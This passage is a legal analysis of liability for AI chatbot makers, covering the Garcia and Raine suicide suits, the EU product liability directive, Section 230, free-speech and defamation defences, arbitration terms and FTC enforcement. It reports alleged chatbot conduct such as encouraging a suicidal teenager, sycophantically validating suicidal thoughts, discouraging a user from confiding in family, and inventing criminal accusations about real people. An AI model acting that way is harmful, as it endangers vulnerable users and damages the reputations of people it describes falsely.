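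This method is easier to apply to social media than to chatbots. On Facebook, other users write the posts and the company builds the features around them. A chatbot developer builds the features and also trains the model that writes the replies, so a "feature" such as excessive flattery consists of words.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app, then rated for ages 12 and up, lets people talk with chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, gave the following account in her complaint, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to assume it was true in its *Order* (2025). Sewell talked mainly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and the conversations became romantic and sexual. Within a few months he was spending more time alone and had left his school basketball team. A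 therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. His parents took his phone away on February 23, 2024. Five days later he found it and told a character he would come home to her. The chatbot encouraged him, and he died by suicide that day.

Garcia sued in October 2024. The defendants included the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, the founders' former employer, which both rejoined in 2024. She claimed strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protected the app's output and that the app was not a product.

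Judge Anne Conway rejected most of their motions to dismiss on May 21, 2025. She held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) lists the design choices behind this holding: characters with human mannerisms, no check on users' ages, no way to exclude indecent content, and no tools for reporting problems. Conway accepted that conversations with the characters may have ultimately harmed Sewell, but reasoned that those conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

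That reasoning could cover almost any complaint about a chatbot's words, because every conversation depends on the chatbot's design and a plaintiff could recast the complaint as one about how the company built it. Goldman, a law professor and longtime critic of such suits, argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the line between the app's defects and its expression is illusory, since nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He would keep all online services outside product liability.

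Goldman's objection is stronger against some of Garcia's alleged defects than others. A court can decide whether an app should have kept out a 14-year-old without reading any conversations, but it would have to read them to assess the human mannerisms, which according to the complaint included stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm". Goldman also argues that a missing age check can't be a defect because the First Amendment would prevent the government from requiring one. The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month later by upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material.

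The speech ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive speech, comparing the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend her customers' rights. She then wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech, which left her room to reach the opposite conclusion once she had seen more evidence. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but she thought it had not explained how they were alike in the relevant respects. Goldman finds her reluctance to call the output speech plainly wrong, because stringing words together is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls the analysis cursory.

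Conway ruled briefly on the other claims. On negligence, she found that releasing the app to the public created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control. Joshi needs much the same reasoning in her suit over the Florida State University shooting. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known of the dangers. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the only claim to fail was intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct.

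None of this established that Character.AI was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. Garcia's lawyers overstated what they had won. Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) states that the company's language model is a product and that its outputs are not protected speech. Conway held that the app was a product, and only for claims about its design. The announcement also says the founders are subject to the court's jurisdiction, although she had allowed them to contest jurisdiction again after 90 days.

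Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early. In January 2026 the parties settled without publishing the terms. No jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed her ruling, so the ruling binds no other judge. It still helps plaintiffs, because a complaint that survives a motion to dismiss makes a settlement more likely, and lawyers drafting later complaints could see which allegations had worked.

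### Google as the maker of a component

The ruling on Google is the part of *Garcia* that matters most to companies that only supply models. A component maker can be liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. A company that sells a non-defective engine for somebody else's badly designed aircraft is normally not liable under either rule.

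Garcia alleged that engineers first built the underlying model at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without the specialised chips Google supplied through its cloud service. Conway found these allegations sufficient for the claim against Google to proceed, but added that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology that Google had made public and that was similar to Google's LaMDA language model. Google told Law360 that it did not create, design or manage the app or any part of it. The case settled, so no court will resolve the dispute.

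Goldman worries that anyone who offers a language model for use in other companies' products could become strictly liable for harm from those products. That goes further than the ruling, which rested on an unusually close relationship between the two companies. But a developer that sells hosted access to its model supplies a component more clearly than Google did. If the model itself is defective, for example because it reinforces users' delusions in any app, the developer could be liable even if it took no part in the integration.

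An open-weight developer's published weights are themselves part of the finished app, so Conway's remark about similar public technology may not protect the developer. However, a maker is generally not liable for a defect that someone else introduces by substantially altering the product. A company that downloads a model and trains away its refusals has altered it, but a plaintiff could answer that the developer knew how easily people do this. *Garcia* is also less useful to plaintiffs suing an open-weight developer, because missing age checks and reporting tools are defects in an app, not in a file of weights. That leaves the model's own behaviour, where design is hardest to distinguish from expression.

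Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing, a claim that requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. To show knowledge, Garcia pointed to Google employees' research on the dangers of such models and to Google's refusal in 2021 to release LaMDA on the basis of its safety and fairness policies. Internal safety work that had kept LaMDA off the market therefore helped keep Google in a lawsuit over a different model. It would still be risky for a company to respond by studying dangers less, since ignorance is no defence to strict liability and a plaintiff could call it negligent.

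### *Raine* and the coordinated suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. According to Edelson (2026), the family's law firm, this was the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. The suit alleges that the model GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the claims as strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and breach of California's unfair competition law.

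In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI attributed the death to misuse of ChatGPT. In product liability, misuse is a defence only when the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI could very likely have foreseen that some of its hundreds of millions of users would be suicidal teenagers. The family will probably have more difficulty proving causation, because a jury would have to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in Adam's life.

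Seven more suits followed in November. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one over the death of Zane Shamblin, 23, whose parents allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. The plaintiffs in the seven suits asked for a single judge to handle their cases together with the Raines'. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request on February 3 and added four newer cases, bringing the total in proceeding No. 5431 to twelve. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order does not give their reasons, but coordination tends to delay the case that is furthest ahead.

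The plaintiffs' petition blamed the harm on several features of ChatGPT:

- a persistent memory that stored intimate personal details
- mannerisms that imitated human empathy
- heightened sycophancy, meaning a tendency to mirror and affirm whatever the user felt
- a tendency to prolong conversations
- constant availability, which could displace human relationships

The complaint also alleged that OpenAI had released the product without reasonable safety testing and had failed to warn consumers. A court could assess the memory feature separately from any particular conversation, but not sycophancy, because the evidence for it consists of what ChatGPT wrote. These plaintiffs therefore depend more heavily than Garcia did on a court accepting that how a model speaks is part of its design. That argument is reasonable, since developers choose how to train a model to speak and can measure the results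 before release.

The proceeding included 19 cases when the court appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) dates those appointments to August and names Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. By December 1 the proceeding had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

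Mathias Habib died in April 2026 at age 15. In October, Tech Justice Law filed his father's suit along with two others, for adults who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis and who are now recovering (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The father alleges that ChatGPT led Mathias, unprompted, into bleak philosophical discussions, and that when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. Because Mathias died a year after Adam Raine, the case may test any safeguards OpenAI added in between.

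No ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product had surfaced in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* by the start of December 2026, and neither had a trial date. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings. The February order had paused challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge took over. Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases, and in August he was still organising the plaintiffs' lawyers.

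OpenAI's position has some merit, since its customers get access to a system that the company keeps changing, and they own nothing afterwards. But the usual reasons for strict liability also apply. OpenAI supplies the same system to everyone, controls its design, and can spread the cost of injuries across its customers, who cannot inspect the model before using it. Nobody at OpenAI exercises individual judgement for a user the way a doctor or an accountant would.

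If OpenAI wins the argument, the families would keep their negligence claims but lose *Barker*'s shift in the burden of proof and the chance to use OpenAI's later improvements as evidence of a defect. Similarly, in 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims in California's coordinated social media cases but let the negligence claims proceed. A service provider can also face other claims. Epstein Becker Green describes a suit filed in Illinois in March 2026 in which the insurer Nippon Life treats ChatGPT as a professional service and accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence.

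A federal court could rule first. One of the coordinated cases, *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, concerns a woman whose son killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related federal suit in favour of the state case, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported. Seven suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, also in federal court in San Francisco, allege that OpenAI gave the killer a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT, according to Michigan Public (2026).

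Product liability is attractive in such cases because California has extended it to bystanders since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). A victim who never used the product does not have to show that the company had a duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime, but must still prove that the defect caused the crime.

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that these suits can also bring out information about a technology's risks once people are using it. Regulators struggle to write rules before they understand those risks, according to The Regulatory Review's summary of her work, *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*. She draws mainly on medical devices, where the FDA can act on what a lawsuit reveals. A chatbot that is not a medical device has no comparable regulator. A confidential settlement also stops the information from coming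 out, and *Garcia* ended in one before trial.

### The European Union's revised directive

American judges are still arguing about whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) includes software in its definition of a product. According to the preamble, this applies whether people download the software or use it over a network, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. OpenAI therefore could not avoid the directive by describing ChatGPT as a hosted service. The directive is not an AI-specific statute, since it applies equally to toasters and accounting programs.

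A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product may keep learning after release. Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so someone with medically confirmed psychosis could claim without a physical injury. It also covers some damage to property and personal data, but not financial loss alone.

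The directive also helps claimants prove their case, which is likely to be the hardest part of suing an AI developer. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, causation or both, provided that the claimant shows them to be likely. Companies can rebut these presumptions. They can also generally avoid liability for a defect that no one could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Developers who do not fully understand their own models will probably rely on it, but it does not cover a danger that other researchers had already described.

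In both the US and the EU, product liability claims over a chatbot's advice face the difficulty that information may not count as a product. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product, and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. The EU's Court of Justice had already held in the *Krone* case (2021) that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. A developer will probably argue that a chatbot's bad advice is also information. The claimant would answer that the defect is in the software that generated the advice. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments under the new directive.

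Free and open-source software falls outside the directive when someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A university group that posts a model for other researchers would probably be exempt. A company is acting commercially if it charges for its software, or supplies it in exchange for personal data that it uses for anything other than improving security or compatibility. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a company that gives its weights away and earns money indirectly, from cloud services or from the attention the release attracts. Some open-weight licences also restrict how people may use the model, so these models may not count as free and open-source. When a manufacturer builds exempt software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the original developer, is liable for defects in that software.

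The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, so families whose losses involved GPT-4o in 2025 cannot use it. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. Hosted models may not stay outside the new directive for long, because its preamble treats a product as new once it is substantially modified, and developers update their models every few months.

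Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, people injured there could not rely on the directive alone to sue a private company, because a directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. They would have to ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, or sue the state for its delay.

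## Defences from free speech, platform immunity and contract terms

A plaintiff who can prove carelessness or a defect may still lose, because some defences don't depend on how the company behaved. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, protects internet companies from lawsuits over what other people post. The First Amendment limits liability for speech, and most users of hosted models have accepted terms that restrict their right to sue. By the end of 2024, no American court had decided whether Section 230 or the First Amendment covers what a model writes.

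### Section 230 and text that a model writes

The immunity has three elements. The defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", which includes nearly any website or app. The claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information. That information must come from "another information content provider", meaning somebody other than the defendant. If a Facebook user libels a neighbour, all three elements are met, and the neighbour can sue the user but not Meta.

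ChatGPT easily meets the first element, and the second depends on what the plaintiff complains about. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a speeding car blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let them sue because they were challenging Snap's design rather than anything it had published. A complaint about a missing age check could avoid Section 230 in the same way, but a defamation claim could not, because the wrong it alleges is publishing the statement.

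The third element is the hardest for a developer to meet. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* quotes the statutory definition of a content provider, which covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Several parties can be providers of the same text, and a developer loses the immunity if it is one of them. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website helps develop content when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A model that generates a false claim of a criminal conviction contributes the unlawful words themselves.

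A developer could attribute a chatbot's words to whoever wrote its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* rejects the argument that chatbots only "remix" existing information when a falsehood did not exist until the chatbot produced it. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before. A ruling about the data broker LiveRamp supports this reply. According to *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog, the court treated LiveRamp as a content provider because it had helped to create the dossiers it sold, even though some of the material in them came from others.

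The argument that a model only remixes other people's material is stronger when the model repeats a false statement from a web page, because courts have long protected websites that select and lightly edit such material. In the Florida State University case, it might also help OpenAI with the facts about guns, but not with the model's months of sympathetic replies, which nobody else wrote. A developer usually can't blame the user's prompt either, because a user who asks an honest question supplies none of the libel. An exception is a user who dictates a libel and asks the model to improve the grammar, since that user has supplied most of it.

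Most commentators expected that Section 230 would not protect AI developers. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* called the question untested but noted that Justice Neil Gorsuch had suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court argument that the statute would not cover chatbots. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, took the same view. But Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025), thought courts would keep stretching the immunity as far as they could. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a bill to prevent that, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

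The closest decision so far is *Bouck v. Meta*, in which victims of a stock fraud sued over scam advertisements on Facebook, alleging that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated some of the text and images. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that the scammers had inspired the wording, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". On the same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements written by scammers. Goldman describes both rulings in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) and suggests one reading under which anything new that a model writes falls outside the immunity.

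Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that this was only a ruling on a motion to dismiss, which other courts may not follow. The plaintiffs eventually lost. In June Seeborg held that a federal statute barred their suit under state law because, if Meta had helped write the advertisements, the suit was about false statements that induced people to buy securities. That statute would not bar a suit by the family of someone who died after talking to a chatbot. Seeborg is also the judge in the federal suit over the murder-suicide that followed long conversations with ChatGPT, so his ruling on the motion to dismiss probably indicates how he would receive a Section 230 defence there.

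An appeals court may not settle the question soon. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 immunity. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticises the ruling. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) makes a similar complaint, since much of the statute's value to a defendant lay in ending cases before the expense of evidence and trial. A developer that loses on Section 230 in a federal court in California will now normally have to settle, or finish the case before a higher court considers the point.

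Deployers may have a better claim to platform immunity than developers. A shop that displays answers from OpenAI's model could argue that the content came from another provider, OpenAI, although this argument weakens if the shop wrote the instructions that led to the harmful answer. If a court accepted the argument, the victim would have to sue the developer instead.

### Free speech and harmful works

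American courts have usually refused to hold publishers liable for what people did after reading, watching or playing something. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), a 14-year-old boy died after trying a sexual strangulation practice that a magazine had described. A jury awarded damages, but a federal appeals court overturned the award. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three girls killed in a Kentucky school shooting sued the makers of video games and a film that the killer had enjoyed, but the parents lost before trial.

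These courts drew on *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), under which a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is intended to cause imminent lawless action and likely to do so. Damages can silence a publisher as effectively as a fine. If a studio had to pay whenever a disturbed viewer copied a scene, it would cut the scene for everybody.

Character Technologies relied on this line of cases in *Garcia*, and Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thought the company had a strong argument. His *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (2025) describes "a mountain of case-law precedent" for dismissing negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech blamed for a minor's suicide. He considers the users' right to receive speech especially important, because a court that relies on it does not have to decide whether the speaker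 is the chatbot or the company. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court similarly relied on readers' rights, rather than those of the foreign senders, when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing for communist propaganda from abroad.

FIRE instead focuses on the creator, arguing that AI output deserves the same protection as expression made with any other tool. It also asked for an immediate appeal in *Garcia*, because a trial judge's doubt about whether output is speech could otherwise stand for years without review. The case later settled, leaving that doubt unreviewed.

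Relying on the right to receive speech also lets developers avoid contradicting a Section 230 defence. A company that calls a chatbot's words its own expression can hardly claim under Section 230 that somebody else provided them. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning, holding that if the platform's recommendations were its own speech, as a recent Supreme Court decision implied, Section 230 did not cover them.

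A court order against an AI company can affect users' rights even when no user is a party to the case. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a running collection of Volokh's posts, mentions an order that made OpenAI cut off a mentally ill and dangerous user's access to ChatGPT for three weeks. Volokh asks whether it matters that the user was not a party and so could not assert his own free speech rights. Calvert sees a related problem in Garcia's request for an order changing how the characters talk, because the order would have affected millions of conversations that hurt nobody.

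Courts did not always accept the free speech defence in the older cases. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road. California's Supreme Court upheld the award to the driver's family, holding that the First Amendment does not excuse a broadcaster for creating a foreseeable danger. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for such instructions has good evidence that it does not intend to help them.

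Plaintiffs mostly answer the free speech defence by saying that they are suing over conduct rather than speech. A general law does not violate the First Amendment just because it burdens a publisher. Newspapers, for example, must obey fire regulations. Requiring an age check could plausibly count as regulating conduct, but ordering a company to make its chatbot less flattering would regulate what the chatbot says. Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia* left this unresolved because she declined, only for the time being, to call the chatbot's output speech.

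A better reason to distinguish a chatbot from a magazine is that the developer of a hosted chatbot can withhold an answer from one user without affecting others. *Hustler* printed one article for all its readers and could not have withheld it from a particular boy. A hosted chatbot writes each answer for one person, often after that person has disclosed his age or his plans. Being able to refuse one user weakens the fear of censoring everyone for the sake of a few, though a cautious company may still refuse novelists and worried parents along with the dangerous user. The distinction does not help against an open-weight developer, which never sees the conversation. Whether the weights themselves are speech is a separate issue that arises mainly under export controls.

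### Defamation suits over invented facts

Defamation law punishes speech, so courts have already built First Amendment limits into it. The plaintiff must show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact to a third person, and was at fault. A private plaintiff normally has to prove only negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

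*Walters v. OpenAI* is the only one of these suits known to have reached a judgment. Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age* identifies the journalist who received the false embezzlement claim as Fred Riehl. He pasted a link to a real lawsuit into ChatGPT, which told him it could not open links and then invented a summary. Riehl knew about the warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, found out within about 90 minutes that the claim was false, and never published it. Judge Cason concluded that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact.

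Her ruling on fault matters more for developers. Walters argued that OpenAI showed actual malice by promoting ChatGPT for research when it knew that the model sometimes invents things. Cason required evidence that someone at OpenAI had reason to know that this particular output was probably false. Walters had no such evidence, and he had suffered no actual loss. If other courts agree, a public figure cannot win by showing only that a company released a model knowing that it makes false statements, however high the error rate.

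The reasoning on disclaimers may not extend far beyond Riehl. Volokh has argued that a statement, like a rumour, can be defamatory even when its audience knows it carries a considerable risk of error. He quotes OpenAI's warning, in its GPT-4 documentation, that invented facts can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users learn to trust it.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has had more success than Walters with a different theory of fault. He settled his suit against Meta in August 2025 and then advised the company on bias in its AI. That October he sued Google over 22 statements by its AI products, including false claims that he had sexually assaulted women, taken part in the January 6 riot and shot a man. Google replied that he had deliberately misused its tools to make them "hallucinate" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s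 AI defamation lawsuit*).

On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had challenged only publication, malice and damages. It did not rely on Section 230, and it assumed for the motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling settles neither question. Adams distinguished *Walters* because that ruling came after the parties had exchanged evidence. Starbuck's complaint did not show what disclaimer appeared or to whom, and Adams would not rely on Google's assertions about it.

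Starbuck's best evidence of malice is notice. He alleges that he wrote to Google twice in the summer of 2025, before any of the 22 statements, and that Google did nothing. He will eventually have to prove that the specific people responsible for the output acted with malice, and it is unclear who those people are when a model writes the statement. Adams left open whether Google's legal department might be among them.

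Other parts of his case look much weaker. Google's chatbot is the source for both the claim that false statements reached 2,843,917 users and the "admission" that Google engineered it to harm political opponents. Since the chatbot invented crimes, it could presumably have invented these as well. Adams let both allegations stand because Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible, a lower standard than the federal requirement of plausibility.

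The solar contractor Wolf River Electric may have the strongest claim. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, customers cancelled contracts in late 2024 after Google searches showed a statement that the state attorney general had sued the company over its sales practices. No government had ever sued it. Wolf River therefore has measurable losses and customers who apparently believed the statement, and if the court treats it as a private figure, it need only prove negligence. It filed in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. Google moved the case to federal court, but The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back in January 2026 because Google had missed the deadline. No decision on the merits had been reported by early December.

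Google has also relied on disclaimers in a defamation suit brought by James Keene, a former FBI operative. Its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had described him as serving a life sentence for murder. In January 2026 Google argued that ordinary users would not take the summaries as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September because the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene now also alleges that false summaries continued for well over a year after he first complained.

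A Munich court rejected the same defence outright. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the judges treated a Google AI Overview as a self-contained statement and did not accept that readers knew to check it. They ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims. Google said it would appeal.

Defamation law puts more pressure on a company after a complaint than before a release, because testing can measure how often a model invents facts but cannot identify everyone it will invent them about. Once somebody has complained, a developer that hosts its model can filter answers about that person and will find it hard to justify not doing so, whereas an open-weight developer can correct only its next version.

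### Arbitration clauses, liability caps and "as is" licences

A developer can also limit its liability by contract. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's consumer terms required individual arbitration for most disputes with American users and capped the company's liability at $100 or the past year's payments, whichever was greater. An arbitrator decides the case privately, without a jury and with very little chance of appeal. Since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), companies have been able to use these clauses to prevent class actions, so a user with a small loss often has no claim worth pursuing.

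Contract terms that limit liability are much less effective when someone is badly hurt. Courts generally don't let a seller disclaim liability for a defective product that injures a person, and California courts will not enforce a waiver of liability for fraud or gross negligence. The revised European directive goes further and forbids contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. Liability caps matter mostly for financial losses, for example when a coding agent deletes a business customer's database.

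Children can usually cancel contracts they have accepted, but Character Technologies tried to rely on its terms in a Texas case. The injured teenager's mother told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had sought arbitration, with liability capped at $100, under terms her son accepted at 15.

When a user dies, whether an arbitration clause they accepted binds their relatives can depend on the state. California generally treats a wrongful death claim as the relatives' own, so the clause does not bind them. In *Laizure v. Avante at Leesburg* (2013), Florida's Supreme Court held that a nursing home's arbitration clause did bind a resident's relatives. The parents of an adult ChatGPT user who died could therefore get a jury trial in California but might have to arbitrate in Florida.

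Developers usually license open-weight models "as is", without promising that they work or are safe. The Apache 2.0 licence, which the French developer Mistral used for several models, excludes liability for negligence as far as the law allows. But it excludes only liability "to You", the person who accepts the licence, so it doesn't cover claims by someone who never accepted it and is injured by an app built on the model. Meta's Llama 3 licence also requires users to indemnify Meta, which means covering its costs if a third party sues over their use of the model. Meta could recover those costs from a large company, but not from a criminal it can't identify.

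Contract terms most clearly fail to bind bystanders. Vandana Joshi's claim over her husband's death does not arise from anything either of them did with ChatGPT. A developer might still invoke its terms if the victim had a chatbot account, as many people now do, though a court would probably find the account too remote from the claim. Disney tried a similar argument in 2024, when it sought arbitration of a suit over a woman's fatal allergic reaction at a restaurant because her husband had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It gave up after a public outcry.

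These clauses do not bind public enforcers either. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court let the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission seek damages for a worker who had agreed to arbitrate, because the agency had not agreed to do so.

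## Federal enforcement against deceptive and unfair practices

A chatbot's terms of service do not bind public enforcers such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act. Section 5 forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce and covers nearly every for-profit business, whether it trains a model or only uses one. Companies do not need the FTC's approval to release a model. The agency investigates practices already under way, usually settles, and publishes an order listing what the company must stop doing. Most of its AI cases up to December 2026 were about false marketing, and only a few about harm done by the technology itself.

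### Deception and published safety claims

A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the claim fooled any particular person, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes in comments to the agency. It also does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

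Companies also need evidence for their claims. Since a 1972 decision about a Pfizer sunburn remedy, the FTC has treated an objective claim about a product as implying that the seller already has a reasonable basis for it. A developer that advertises a model as safe for teenagers must therefore have evidence for that claim before running the advertisement. This requirement is the closest deception law comes to imposing a duty before release, but a developer can avoid it by not making the claim.

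A voluntary promise becomes enforceable in much the same way. No general federal law required websites to publish privacy policies in the 1990s, but many did, and the FTC brought cases against companies that broke them, starting with GeoCities in 1998. It could treat safety policies similarly. Suppose a developer's website states that the company tests whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, but the company then skips the test to meet a launch date. The statement is false, and it is no defence that the law never required the test.

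The FTC might still have trouble proving that the statement was material, since most people choose a chatbot for help with emails and homework. The agency presumes that express claims are material, but the developer could try to rebut this by arguing that it wrote its safety framework for policymakers and that customers never read it. Vague wording would also protect the developer, because a sentence such as "we take safety seriously" is probably too general to be false. If the developer openly weakens its policy before the next release, nobody has been misled about that release.

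Cases over silence are harder to bring. An omission is deceptive if it turns what the company did say into a half-truth, as when a developer publishes the safety tests its model passed and leaves out the one it failed. A developer that publishes nothing has made no claim that an omission could render misleading. In *International Harvester* (1984), a tractor maker knew that hot fuel could spurt from the tank and burn the driver, but did not warn farmers adequately. The Commission declined to call this deceptive, partly because every product has countless features that its seller does not mention. Instead, it found the silence unfair under a separate and more demanding test.

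### The unfairness test

The FTC can bring an unfairness case regardless of what the company said. Under a 1994 amendment to the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. This weighing of injury against benefit resembles Hand's formula for negligence.

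Congress had reasons to keep the test narrow. In 1978 the FTC proposed limiting television advertisements for sugary foods on children's programmes. According to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), the Washington Post mocked the agency as a "great national nanny" and Congress then curbed its powers. Under the 1994 definition, the FTC also cannot rely mainly on public policy to call a practice unfair, so it could not challenge a release just because it thought developers were racing each other unwisely.

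The words "likely to cause" allow the Commission to act before anyone is hurt, but they may not cover an unlikely catastrophe. In its case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed a file on about 9,300 patients to a file-sharing network, the Commission reasoned that an injury could be "likely" despite a low probability if it would be severe enough. Hand's formula would treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $5 billion loss the same way. In 2016 a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, suspended the Commission's order during the appeal and called the Commission's reading of "likely" unreasonable.

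The same court threw out the order in 2018 for a different reason, that it was too vague to enforce. The order told LabMD to maintain a reasonable security programme without specifying what it had to contain. An order to test AI models "reasonably" would have the same flaw. The FTC would have to name particular tests and precautions, and experts do not agree on what those should be.

*FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) is a more favourable precedent for the FTC. After hackers stole hotel guests' card details, the Third Circuit let the agency pursue the hotel company for poor security even though no regulation specified what security it needed. The court also rejected the argument that the hackers' crimes excused the company, because a business can be responsible for foreseeable harm that others inflict. A developer whose model helps criminals would face similar reasoning, but the FTC would still have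 to show that the harm outweighed the model's benefits to everyone else.

### Why a first violation costs little

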